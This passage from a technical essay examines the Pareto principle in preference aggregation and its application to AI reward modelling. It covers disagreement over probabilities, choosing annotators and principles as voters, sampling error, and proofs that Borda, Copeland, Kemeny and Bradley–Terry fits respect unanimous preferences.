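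- Ann prefers having a library to not having one, and Ben is indifferent. By strong Pareto, the planner must prefer having one too.
- Ann would rather have a plan that builds the library only if revenue rises than a plan that builds it only if revenue does not rise. Ben is indifferent, so the planner must agree with Ann. For a planner who maximises expected utility and wants the library, that is possible only if a rise is more likely than not.
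- The same reasoning applies to the pool. Ben would rather tie it to revenue not rising, and Ann is indifferent, so the planner must think a rise less likely than not.

The planner cannot think both. If Ann and Ben had the same beliefs, the contradiction would not arise, and Harsanyi's method would work.

Mongin's general result is that, under some technical conditions, a planner of this kind cannot satisfy strong Pareto. Weak Pareto leads to a form of dictatorship, in which the planner takes over one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities. According to Mongin, most writers on the problem prefer to give up Pareto and keep the requirement that the planner be rational in Savage's sense. He finds the argument for this incomplete, because nobody has shown that a planner must meet the same standard of rationality as an individual. His objection to spurious unanimity does not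 need that assumption.

### Restricted Pareto principles

If disagreement about probabilities causes the trouble, we can limit the Pareto principle, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do, to choices between options whose results depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. People may still value the results differently. Under their technical assumptions, a society that maximises expected utility satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities.

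The condition does not require society to approve the duel, because the duellists disagree about who will win. If society gives them equal weight, it averages their beliefs and assigns each man a 50% chance of winning. Their utilities add up to 1 − 3 = −2 whoever wins, so society ranks the duel below peace even though both men prefer the duel.

Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep more of the original principle. They would let a change count as an improvement when it passes two tests:

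- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, given his or her own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would prefer it if they all held those beliefs.

Neither the parties nor society need to hold the beliefs used in the second test. The duel fails because no single probability is both above 75% and below 25%. An insurance contract can pass even if the parties disagree. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance of losing a crop worth $100,000, the insurer thinks the chance is 1%, and the premium is $1,500. At a shared estimate of 1%, the insurer expects to gain $500, and the farmer may well pay $500 more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. The 2014 principle therefore distinguishes trades that share risk from trades that exist only because people disagree. The 2004 principle applies to neither, because it covers only cases where probabilities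 match.

Agreement about probabilities is not always trustworthy either. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white, and let E be the event that both people or neither of them drew a white ball. A person who has drawn a white ball gives E a probability of 10%, because E then requires the other person to have drawn one too. If both people report 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, and that E has certainly happened.

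If both people are now offered a choice between a prize if E has happened and the same prize if it has not, both will choose the second option and get nothing. They agree about the probabilities and the value of the prize, so both restricted principles support their choice. The averaging formula also fails, because the average of 10% and 10% is 10%. Letting the two people talk solves the problem, because once each hears the other's estimate, both will realise that E has happened and reverse their preference.

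Some economists avoid the problem by applying Pareto only to final outcomes. On this approach, which Mongin calls the ex post school, the planner respects what everyone wants to happen but uses separate probabilities to judge risky plans. The planner is then not bound by people's mistaken beliefs, but still needs a way to choose the probabilities.

### Misinformed and adaptive preferences

A unanimous preference may also rest on a shared error. All the residents might want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. He thought social utility should depend only on true preferences.

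The distinction is plausible when people would thank us for correcting a factual mistake, but dangerous when we have to guess what they would want after ideal reflection. Someone's theory about the voters could then override almost any unanimous preference. Chang notes that a Pareto principle for true preferences could in theory justify forcing a trade on two people who have both refused it.

A unanimous preference may also be adaptive. People who have never had certain opportunities may stop wanting them, so their agreement may reflect what they have learned to expect. Pennington, in *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, criticises Sen for using adaptation to separate what people say they want from their underlying interests, and compares this with policies that "nudge" people away from fatty foods. The risk of paternalism is real, but we can often respond to adaptation by offering people more options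 and asking them again, without overruling them.

### Kaplow and Shavell's case for the principle

All these exceptions let something other than people's welfare, as they themselves see it, decide a ranking. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that any standard that gives independent weight to something besides individual utilities, such as rights or fairness, will sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone.

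The proof is short. Let F be a function that scores complete descriptions of the world.

1. If F does not depend only on utilities, there are two states x and y in which everyone has the same utility but F scores x higher.
2. Improve y slightly by giving everybody a little more of some good that they all want. Everyone now prefers the improved state, y⁺, to x.
3. If F changes continuously with the amount of that good, a small enough improvement leaves y⁺ with a lower score than x.

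So F ranks x above y⁺, although everyone prefers y⁺. For example, suppose F adds up two people's utilities and gives a bonus of 1 if punishments fit the crimes. If both people have a utility of 10 and the punishments fit, the score is 21. If both have 10.4 and the punishments do not fit, the score is 20.8. F ranks the first state higher, even though both people are better off in the second.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, objected that the proof covers only a single profile of utility functions. Social choice theorists usually define welfarism as also requiring society to use the same function of utilities for every profile, which the proof does not establish without further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply also under that title, accepted the point but called it irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they attack, such as making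 the punishment fit the crime, already depend on more than utilities within a single society.

Chang's more practical answer is to let fairness decide only when people's preferences conflict. A fairness principle that always gives way to unanimity can never make everyone worse off. But applying this idea pair by pair can produce cycles. One appears if we add a third state to the example, z, in which punishments again do not fit and the two people have utilities of 30 and 9. Pareto puts y⁺ above x. The two people disagree about x and z, so fairness puts x above z. They also disagree about z and y⁺, which are equally unfair, so the higher total puts z above y⁺. Chang describes social welfare functions that include fairness, respect Pareto and still rank all outcomes without cycles. They give up conditions that theorists often impose, such as continuity or independence, which Chang considers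 too restrictive.

Others can accept Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion and keep their principles. The theorem proves that conflicts exist, but not that they are common or that the losses are large. Someone who thinks fitting punishments are worth a small loss to everyone has not made a logical mistake. Kaplow and Shavell challenge them to explain whom the principle benefits in such a case, which is hard to do by appealing to fairness between people when all of them would choose otherwise.

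Their argument does not justify deferring to spurious unanimity. They assume that people fully understand how each situation affects them, and F scores complete descriptions of the world. A complete description of the duel includes who wins it, and whoever loses would have preferred peace. The argument does apply to Sen's two readers, because both know exactly what p and l involve.

### Questions to ask of a unanimous pair

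Before enforcing a unanimous pair, we can ask the following questions.

- **What do the rankings record?** Voters may rank an option highly for tactical reasons, or want something that is bad for them. A labelling error can also create an agreement that never existed.
- **Does the choice belong to one person?** If so, check whether that person has agreed to give it up. Ranking the other option higher is not the same as consenting to it.
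- **Do the voters expect the same results?** If they disagree about probabilities, look for a single estimate at which all of them would still prefer the same option. If there is none, they are betting against one another.
- **Does each voter know something the others do not?** Let them share their information and then rank the options again.
- **Would a correction or a wider choice change anyone's ranking?** The correction should concern a particular fact that the voters can check, and the wider choice should be one that they could really have.

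If the answers reveal no such problem, the pair should stand. Disliking what everyone prefers is not enough to set it aside.

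## Choosing the voters, the options and the standard of agreement

Whether voters agree unanimously on a pair of options depends on whose rankings we count. Adding a voter can end unanimity on a pair but never create it. So before checking a ranking, we have to decide who the voters are, which options they compare, and how much evidence of agreement is enough.

### Annotators, groups or principles

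Individual annotators are the obvious choice of voters, because they have preferences of their own and may object if a ranking ignores them. Their instructions affect what their answers mean. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries had to rank responses by personal opinion alone. Annotators who follow a rubric instead record how they interpret it, which may differ from what they like. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that OpenAI selected its labelers partly for their agreement with the company's own researchers. Unanimity among people chosen this way is weak evidence of what anyone else prefers.

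We can also treat a whole group as one voter, for example by taking its majority view. If every annotator prefers a to b, the majority of every group does too, so this choice keeps all the unanimous pairs and usually adds more. There is less reason to require the collective ranking to respect the added pairs. For example, two groups of nine people might each favour a over b by five votes to four. The groups would then be unanimous, even though eight of the eighteen people disagree.

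A group may also have no settled view. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between the responses of six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Some of these reversals would occur even if both pools held the same range of opinions, because two people often agree by chance. Even so, a developer who had hired only one pool would have recorded all these preferences as unanimous.

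Written principles can also be voters. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses using a list of principles. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one response is better than another on all three, the voters agree and the reward model should score that response higher. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters more here than with many annotators, who seldom all agree.

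The number of principles on each side doesn't affect the test, so stating one principle in three different ways is harmless. Adding a minor principle can do harm, because if "be brief" is on the list, no pair in which the better response is longer can be unanimous.

Someone or something must also apply each principle. Buyl and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judge pairs of responses by each of 21 principles separately. They define consensus as at least one principle favouring a response and none favouring the other, which is closer to strong Pareto than to weak Pareto. Principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. When there was a consensus, human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in an Anthropic dataset and 14.4% in one from Peking University.

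Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but the annotators may have had good reasons that were not on the list, or GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o which response it preferred overall, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 7% to 9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The consensus therefore partly reflects the model that applied the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly concludes from these results that the principles people write down can differ from those they enforce. In practice, the voter is a principle together with its interpreter, so it is worth checking whether a second interpreter finds the same unanimous pairs.

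### Which options to compare

The options should all be answers to the same question, and we should choose them before looking at who agrees. We also have to decide how broad an option is. When Jha used the same votes to rank the six models by how often their responses won, experts and crowdworkers produced identical rankings, so the two pools, treated as voters, are unanimous on all 15 pairs of models. They often disagree about single responses. Someone choosing a model to buy may need only the ranking of models, but a reward model has to score responses. The pools might also rank models differently if there were more of them. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching pools would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking.

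How developers select pairs affects how much agreement they find. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, a language model screened 100 pairs of responses per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. This saves effort, but people's agreement on such pairs doesn't reliably indicate how much they would agree on ordinary ones.

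### Who answered which question

Most of the alignment methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only pooled win rates, meaning the share of comparisons in which one response beats another. A pooled rate cannot establish that the voters agree. If a beats b in all ten comparisons, the answers may have come from ten people or from one person asked ten times. If a wins nine of the ten, one person may prefer b, or five people may have answered twice each and one of them made a slip. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which annotator gave each answer.

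Many datasets do not contain this information. Jha could not use the PRISM dataset, in which only one participant rates each conversation, or HelpSteer2, which came with combined scores and no annotator identities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drew on a dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler, so most of it could not be used to measure disagreement. Similarly, in Constitutional AI, the model draws one principle each time it evaluates two responses, according to an Anthropic description quoted by Buyl and colleagues. Developers who want judgments of the same pair under every principle have to collect the others separately.

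Names alone do not help if different people answer different questions. Suppose ten people rank three responses c, a, b and another ten rank them a, b, c. All twenty prefer a to b. A developer records the following comparisons:

- The ten people who rank c first compare a and c, and c wins all ten times.
- The other ten compare b and c, and b wins all ten times.
- One person compares a and b, and a wins.

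The developer then fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each response has its own score, free of any formula. The two sets of ten comparisons favour c over a and b over c equally strongly, so the best fit has c ahead of a and b ahead of c by the same amount, t. The loss is

20 log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + log(1 + e²ᵗ),

which is smallest when t is about 2.2. So b scores about 4.4 points above a, and the model predicts a 99% chance that a person will prefer b, although nobody does.

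If all twenty people had compared all three pairs, a would have beaten b by 20 to 0, and c would have tied with each of them at 10 to 10. The same fitting procedure would then have put a about 1.5 points above b. The violation therefore comes entirely from who answered which question. The failures described in a later section have a different cause, which is a restriction on the form of the reward.

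Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), prove that a fit of this kind cannot score b above a if the recorded counts meet three conditions:

- a beats b more often than b beats a.
- a beats every other response more often than b does.
- Every other response beats a less often than it beats b.

If a fit scored b higher than a under these conditions, swapping the two scores would match the data better. When everyone prefers a to b, the counts tend to meet the conditions if each person judges many evenly chosen pairs. In the example, b beats c ten times and a never beats c, so the counts fail the second condition. They also fail the third.

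The developer has to go back and ask the same people about the same pairs, because neither constraining the fit nor reweighting the data would help. One possible constraint is that the fit must respect every pair on which all the recorded answers agree. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of a beating b 100 times, b beating c once and c beating a once, where this constraint would force all three scores to be equal despite the 100 answers for a over b. Giving each pair equal weight also fails. In the example with twenty people, counting the one comparison of a and b ten times would turn the data into a perfect cycle and tie all three responses, which is still a Pareto violation.

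### How much agreement a sample can show

Even with complete records, annotators can agree by chance. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between two responses, they would all agree in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of cases. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so coin tosses alone would produce about three unanimous pairs.

Mistakes have the opposite effect. If five people all prefer a to b but each mislabels 10% of comparisons, all five choose a in only 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases. The error rate may be higher than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If their preferences had stayed the same and their mistakes were independent, a rate of 68% would mean that they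 mislabelled 20% of comparisons, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Five people who all preferred a to b would then all choose a in only 0.8⁵ = 33% of cases. Some participants may have changed their minds, and the sample is small, but 10% does not look too high.

People can still agree far more often than chance would predict. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images and could also call a tie. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs, compared with the 1.2% expected if each had chosen at random among the three answers. The 42.4% may include unanimous ties, which weak Pareto does not cover.

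To see how the two kinds of error interact, suppose that everyone agrees on 100 of 1,000 pairs, opinion is evenly split on the other 900, and annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons.

| Annotators per pair | True unanimous pairs found | Accidental unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5, one answer each | 59 | 56 |
| 10, one answer each | 35 | 2 |
| 10, majority of three answers each | 75 | 2 |

With five annotators, almost half of the pairs that appear unanimous do so only by chance. Using more annotators removes most of these false cases but also misses more of the truly unanimous pairs. Asking each person three times recovers many of the missed pairs, provided that people do not repeat the same mistake.

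If the annotators are a sample, we also have to ask about the people nobody asked. When a fraction p of the population prefers b, a random sample of n people contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of dissenters:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all five people in a sample prefer a, up to 45% of the population may still prefer b. The bound falls to about 5% with 59 people and 1% with 299. No sample smaller than the whole population can prove that everyone agrees. This problem does not arise if the five people are the only voters, or if the voters are a short list of principles and we consult every one.

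### Why "nearly everyone" is not a safe substitute

Because mistakes hide real agreement, it is tempting to settle for 80% support. Suppose five voters rank five options as follows:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: b, c, d, e, a
- Voter 3: c, d, e, a, b
- Voter 4: d, e, a, b, c
- Voter 5: e, a, b, c, d

Everyone except voter 2 prefers a to b. Only voter 3 opposes ranking b above c, only voter 4 opposes c above d, and only voter 5 opposes d above e. But everyone except voter 1 prefers e to a. These five majority preferences each have 80% support and form a cycle, so every ranking violates at least one of them.

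The number of options needed to produce a cycle depends on the threshold. If each step in a cycle needs the support of q out of n voters, at most n − q voters can oppose it. Every voter must oppose at least one step, because no voter's own ranking is a cycle. A cycle with k steps therefore requires k × (n − q) to be at least n. The smallest such k is the Nakamura number, which *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives as n / (n − q), rounded up. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states that no profile produces a cycle if and only if there are fewer options than this number.

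If the standard of agreement is four voters out of five, cycles become possible once there are 5 options. Requiring 19 out of 20 raises that number to 20, and requiring 99 out of 100 raises it to 100. A chatbot can give far more than 100 answers to most questions, so even the 99-out-of-100 standard allows cycles. Only unanimity rules them out regardless of the number of options.

The best argument for the Pareto condition is that nobody's preference supports a violation, and this argument no longer holds if the threshold is lowered. With 80% support, the other 20% may have good reasons to disagree, and they may be the same people every time. Near-unanimity is still useful for finding pairs to re-examine. If the nearly unanimous pairs in a profile contain no cycle, some ranking respects all of them, and it is fair to ask why the collective ranking does not. But we cannot require an aggregation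 rule to respect all such pairs in every profile.

### When one voter cannot compare the options

A more modest proposal would allow only one exception, and only for a voter who has no view. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that even this leads to cycles. The result concerns rankings of social states in which some people may not exist, and uses two conditions:

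- Minimal almost weak Pareto: for at least one group of n people, with n greater than one, state u ranks above state v whenever n − 1 of them strictly prefer u and the remaining person does not find v at least as good as u. That person may be unable to compare the two, for example because he or she exists in only one of them.
- Acyclicity: if each state in a list ranks above the next, the last does not rank above the first.

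No social ranking satisfies both. The proof does not assume completeness, transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives. For three people, Sakamoto's construction has six states. A higher number means a person is better off, and a dash means the person does not exist.

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
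| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

From each state to the next, two people become worse off and the third cannot compare the two states, so each state ranks above the next. The same is true from state 6 to state 1, which completes the cycle.

The missing comparisons are essential. If the third person were indifferent, and everyone could compare all the states, the first condition would follow from strong Pareto, which the Borda rule satisfies without producing cycles. The risk comes from treating people who cannot compare two states as if they were indifferent between them.

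Sakamoto applies the result to incomplete preferences and to well-being with several dimensions, so it is also relevant when annotators skip a question or a principle does not apply. Buyl and colleagues let GPT-4o report no preference when neither response clearly followed a principle better. If the principle is about privacy, that answer could mean that both responses protect privacy equally well or that privacy is irrelevant to the question. Anyone collecting comparisons should offer separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare".

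One option is to assign a value to whatever a person cannot compare, but Sakamoto argues that any such value is hard to justify. Another is to apply Pareto only where everyone can compare the options, as Hollender and Kraiczy's definition does by covering only pairs that every voter has compared. Sakamoto objects that this gives a kind of veto to anyone who cannot compare, because one missing answer can block what everybody else wants. This is tolerable in a test of rankings, because a missing answer only removes the pair from the test, and the collective ranking can still put the pair in the order that the other voters prefer.

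## Testing a finished ranking and testing a voting rule

Once we know whose rankings count and which options they cover, we can check a collective ranking for Pareto violations by counting. Checking the rule that produced the ranking is harder, because the rule must avoid violations for every combination of rankings that voters could submit.

### Checking one ranking

Every unanimous pair appears in the first voter's ranking, so we can start there:

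1. List every pair that voter 1 ranks strictly, in voter 1's order.
2. Strike out each pair that any other voter reverses or ties. The pairs that remain are the unanimous ones.
3. Look up each remaining pair in the collective ranking. A reversal or a tie counts as a violation.
4. Divide the number of violations by the number of unanimous pairs.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) also reports violations as a percentage of unanimous pairs. Dividing by all pairs instead would make a ranking look better the more the voters disagreed.

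Suppose three voters rank five options:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: c, a, b, e, d
- Voter 3: a, d, b, c, e

We want to test a collective ranking with c first, b second, a and d tied for third, and e last.

| Pair in voter 1's order | Who disagrees | Collective ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | nobody | b above a | reversal |
| a over c | voter 2 | | |
| a over d | nobody | a and d tied | tie |
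| a over e | nobody | a above e | kept |
| b over c | voter 2 | | |
| b over d | voter 3 | | |
| b over e | nobody | b above e | kept |
| c over d | voter 3 | | |
| c over e | nobody | c above e | kept |
| d over e | voter 2 | | |

The voters are unanimous on five pairs, and the ranking violates their preference on two of them, a rate of 40%. Reporting reversals and ties separately is useful because a tie-breaking step may still put a tied pair in the right order.

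With n voters and m options, the check takes at most n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. Doubling the number of voters doubles the work, and doubling the number of options roughly quadruples it. For 100 voters and 1,000 options, the maximum is about 50 million comparisons, which a laptop can finish in seconds.

Checking only options that are next to each other in the collective ranking can miss a Pareto violation. Suppose the ranking is a, b, c, and two voters rank the options c, a, b and b, c, a. The first voter agrees that a is above b, and the second agrees that b is above c. But both prefer c to a, while the ranking puts a above c.

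Transitivity does let us skip some pairs if we only want to know whether a ranking passes. In the table, everyone prefers a to b and b to e, so everyone must prefer a to e. Any collective ranking that keeps the first two pairs also keeps the third, so we don't need to check it. To calculate the rate, we still need all the pairs.

Transitivity also means that one misplaced option can cause many violations. If all voters submit the same ranking of ten options, moving their favourite to the bottom of the collective ranking reverses 9 of the 45 unanimous pairs, or 20%. So we should look at which options the violations involve as well as their number.

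### When rankings are incomplete

If a voter tells us she prefers a to b and b to c, we can infer that she prefers a to c. The standard method for finding all such inferences takes about m³ steps per voter. If a voter's answers form a cycle, we should ask again before inferring anything from them. We also cannot combine answers from different voters. If one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, we still don't know how either of them compares a with c.

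Some comparisons will remain unknown. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009), which studies series of majority votes, handles them by considering every way of completing the rankings. The same idea works for unanimous pairs. A pair (a, b) is certainly unanimous if every voter's answers put a above b, and possibly unanimous if some voters' answers leave the pair open and none contradict it. Violating a certainly unanimous pair counts against the ranking. If the ranking violates a possibly unanimous pair, we can next ask the voters who left it open to compare a and b.

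Missing answers can change the rate a lot. Suppose voter 3 in the example had ranked only a, d and b. The only certain pairs would then be a over b and a over d, and the collective ranking violates both. The rate would rise from 40% to 100%, although neither the ranking nor anyone's preferences had changed.

Ge and colleagues mention another solution, which is to fit a separate model to each voter's answers and use it to predict the rest of that voter's ranking. This fills every gap, but some of the unanimity is then only between predicted preferences.

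### Why one dataset cannot clear a rule

One violation on any profile shows that a rule fails, as it did for plurality, but a rule that passes on one profile may still fail on another. A computer can easily check all 13,824 profiles in which three voters rank four options without ties. With ten voters there are about 63 trillion profiles, and even checking all of those would not cover eleven voters, so we need a proof to show that a rule always passes.

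A small search is still a good way to start, because many rules that fail do so with only three or four options.

### Proofs for Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Suppose that every voter prefers a to b.

On each voter's ballot, b and every option below b are ranked below a. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so each voter gives at least one more point to a than to b. With n voters, a finishes at least n points ahead of b.

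The same argument shows which other scoring rules pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a scoring rule by a list of points for each position on the ballot, in which a lower position never earns more than a higher one. If each position earns more than the next, the rule passes. If two neighbouring positions earn the same, all the voters could put a and b in those positions, with a above b, and the rule would tie them. This is why plurality fails when there are three or more options.

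The Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, ranks a above b when every voter puts a above b. If b beats some option c, then a beats c too, because every voter who puts b above c also puts a above c. Since a also beats b, a scores at least one point more than b. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives this argument in terms of "covering", where a covers b if it beats b and everything that b beats. The proof also works for versions of Copeland that award half a point for a tie, because a beats or ties every option that b ties.

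To prove that the Kemeny rule, which minimises total disagreement, also passes, take any ranking that puts b above a, and exchange the two. Each voter now disagrees with the ranking about one pair fewer, because everyone prefers a to b. The exchange also affects any option c that lies between a and b in the ranking. If there are no ties, each voter ranks a, b and c in one of three ways:

| Voter's order | Disagreements involving c before the exchange | After the exchange |
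|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 |

The exchange never adds a disagreement about c, and it does not affect options that are not between a and b. Total disagreement therefore falls by at least n, so the original ranking cannot have been the Kemeny ranking.

The Kemeny proof assumes that the rule is allowed to return the ranking we get after the exchange. A linear reward cannot produce every ranking, and Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule no longer satisfies Pareto optimality when it must choose from the rankings a linear reward can produce. The proof also assumes that we find the true minimum, which can be very hard with many options. A program that approximates the minimum may return a ranking with violations, but exchanging any pair ranked against a unanimous preference will improve the ranking.

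### A series of majority votes

In the first example with three voters and four candidates, a chairperson's series of majority votes elected D, although everyone preferred B. The voters' rankings were:

- Voter 1: B, D, C, A
- Voter 2: A, B, D, C
- Voter 3: C, A, B, D

A beat B, C beat A, and D beat C, so B was already out when D entered the contest.

The Copeland proof shows why this takes four candidates. B beats every candidate that D beats, but B lost to A, so D could not have beaten A. A fourth candidate, C, had to eliminate A first. With only three candidates, sincere votes and no ties, a candidate cannot win if everyone ranks some other candidate higher.

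There are 12 ways to arrange such a contest between four candidates, since the order of the first two makes no difference. With these voters, A wins in five of them, B and C in three each, and D in one. But we can make any of the 12 fail in the same way by renaming the candidates on the ballots.

Legislatures use procedures like this. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) describes two common ones:

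- The amendment procedure puts options against each other in turn, as the chairperson did. Miller associates it with British and American legislatures.
- The successive procedure takes the options in order and asks whether a majority prefers the current option to all those still to come. If so, that option wins, and otherwise it drops out. Miller associates this with parliaments in continental Europe.

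The successive procedure can fail on the same profile. If the voting order is B, A, C, D, only voter 1 prefers B to all the rest, only voter 2 then prefers A to both C and D, and only voter 3 prefers C to D. B, A and C are therefore each rejected by two votes to one, which leaves D as the winner.

In both failures, people vote sincerely at every step. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, finds that when voters look ahead and vote strategically, procedures that eliminate the options one after another never elect an option that everyone ranks below the same other option. In the chairperson's contest, voter 3 sincerely supports C against A in the second vote and ends up with D, her last choice. If she foresees that C will lose to D, she can vote for A instead, and A then beats D. Some other series of two-way votes can elect an option that everyone ranks below the same other option,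 even with strategic voters.

The Copeland rule also uses only majority comparisons, so majority voting itself is not the problem. But Copeland compares all six pairs, while the chairperson compares only three.

### Raw win rates

Another simple method ranks options by the share of their comparisons that they win. This can fail even when all the voters have exactly the same ranking. Suppose ten people all rank four responses c, a, b, d, and a developer collects 18 comparisons from them:

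- c against a, eight times
- a against b, twice
- b against d, eight times

If everyone answers sincerely, the results are as follows:

| Response | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| b | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| a | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| d | 0 | 8 | 0% |

The method ranks b above a, although everyone prefers a to b and a won both of their direct comparisons. This happens because a mostly faced the best response and b mostly faced the worst. Everyone agrees on the order of all six pairs, and the ranking reverses one of them, a violation rate of 17%.

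If every voter compares every pair, the problem disappears. Each option then takes part in n(m − 1) comparisons, and its number of wins is its Borda score, so ranking by win rate is the same as using the Borda rule. When some options face stronger opponents than others, we need a method that accounts for which opponents each option faced. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each response would order these four correctly.

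### Rules that use chance

Some rules use a lottery, such as random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's ranking. Like an ordinary dictatorship, it satisfies weak Pareto, whichever voter is drawn. In general, a rule that uses chance satisfies weak Pareto if every ranking it might return does, so we can toss a coin between the Borda and Copeland rules without risking a violation.

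It is better to examine how such a rule works and list the rankings it can produce than to rely on running it, since even many runs can miss a violation. Suppose a rule uses Borda 99% of the time and otherwise shuffles the options at random. It has a 0.5% chance of reversing any given unanimous pair, so 100 runs on the same profile would miss the reversal about 61% of the time.

Even if every possible result of a lottery passes the test, the voters may all prefer another option to the lottery itself. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant. One values Thai food at 10, pizza at 9 and sushi at 0, and the other values sushi at 10, pizza at 9 and Thai food at 0. Random dictatorship gives each friend an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, so both would rather have pizza for certain. Weak Pareto for rankings does not rule out this lottery, because rankings do not record how much the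 friends like each option.

### How much a pass is worth

A random ranking without ties ignores the voters, yet it orders each unanimous pair correctly half the time, so it has a 50% chance of passing when there is only one such pair. In the example with five options and five unanimous pairs, 11 of the 120 possible rankings without ties pass, or about 9%.

The encyclopedia's article on voting methods describes 21 voters who rank four candidates:

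- 3 voters: A, B, C, D
- 5 voters: A, C, B, D
- 7 voters: B, D, C, A
- 6 voters: C, B, D, A

The only unanimous pair is B over D. Plurality ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, so it has no violations, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. A report of "0% violations" would be correct but based on a single pair.

Nasipuri and colleagues fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss to data in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 groups, the reward reversed an average of 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs on which a majority agreed but not everyone did. The low rate of Pareto violations therefore did not mean that the reward closely matched the voters' rankings. The reported averages imply that about a quarter of the pairs, or roughly 750 per sample, were unanimous, and that the reward reversed about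 17 of these.

A much smaller test could easily have missed the problem. If each unanimous pair had an independent 2.24% chance of reversal, a test of 20 such pairs would show no violations about 64% of the time.

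## How a fitted reward can reverse a preference that everyone shares

Fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry model is an aggregation rule, so its Pareto optimality has to be proved, just as it does for Borda or Copeland. A proof exists when each response's score can be set independently. That proof fails when one formula produces all the scores, and a reward model needs such a formula to score responses that nobody has compared.

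### When every response has its own score

Suppose n voters each compare every pair of responses once, and let n(y, z) be the number who prefer y to z. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, this means

Σ [n σ(r(y) − r(z)) − n(y, z)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all other responses z. Each term is the number of votes that the model predicts for y against z, minus the number that y received. Rearranging gives

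Σ n(y, z) = n Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score. Since σ(0) = 1/2, adding n/2 to both sides makes the right side a sum over all responses, including y. The right side is then the same increasing function of the fitted score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. If everyone prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda score, so the fit ranks a higher too.

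Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

In the first example with three voters and four candidates, the Borda scores were 6 for B, 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for D. The fitted scores are about 0.53, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.53. The fit correctly ranks B above D, but the gap of 1.06 between them predicts that only 74% of voters prefer B, when all of them do. The prediction is too low because B won only six of its nine comparisons, so the equation requires the predictions for B to average two-thirds.

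Sometimes no finite scores minimise the loss. If all voters rank one set of responses above all the others, widening the gap between the two sets' scores always improves the fit. This doesn't violate Pareto optimality, because the responses that everyone prefers get the higher scores.

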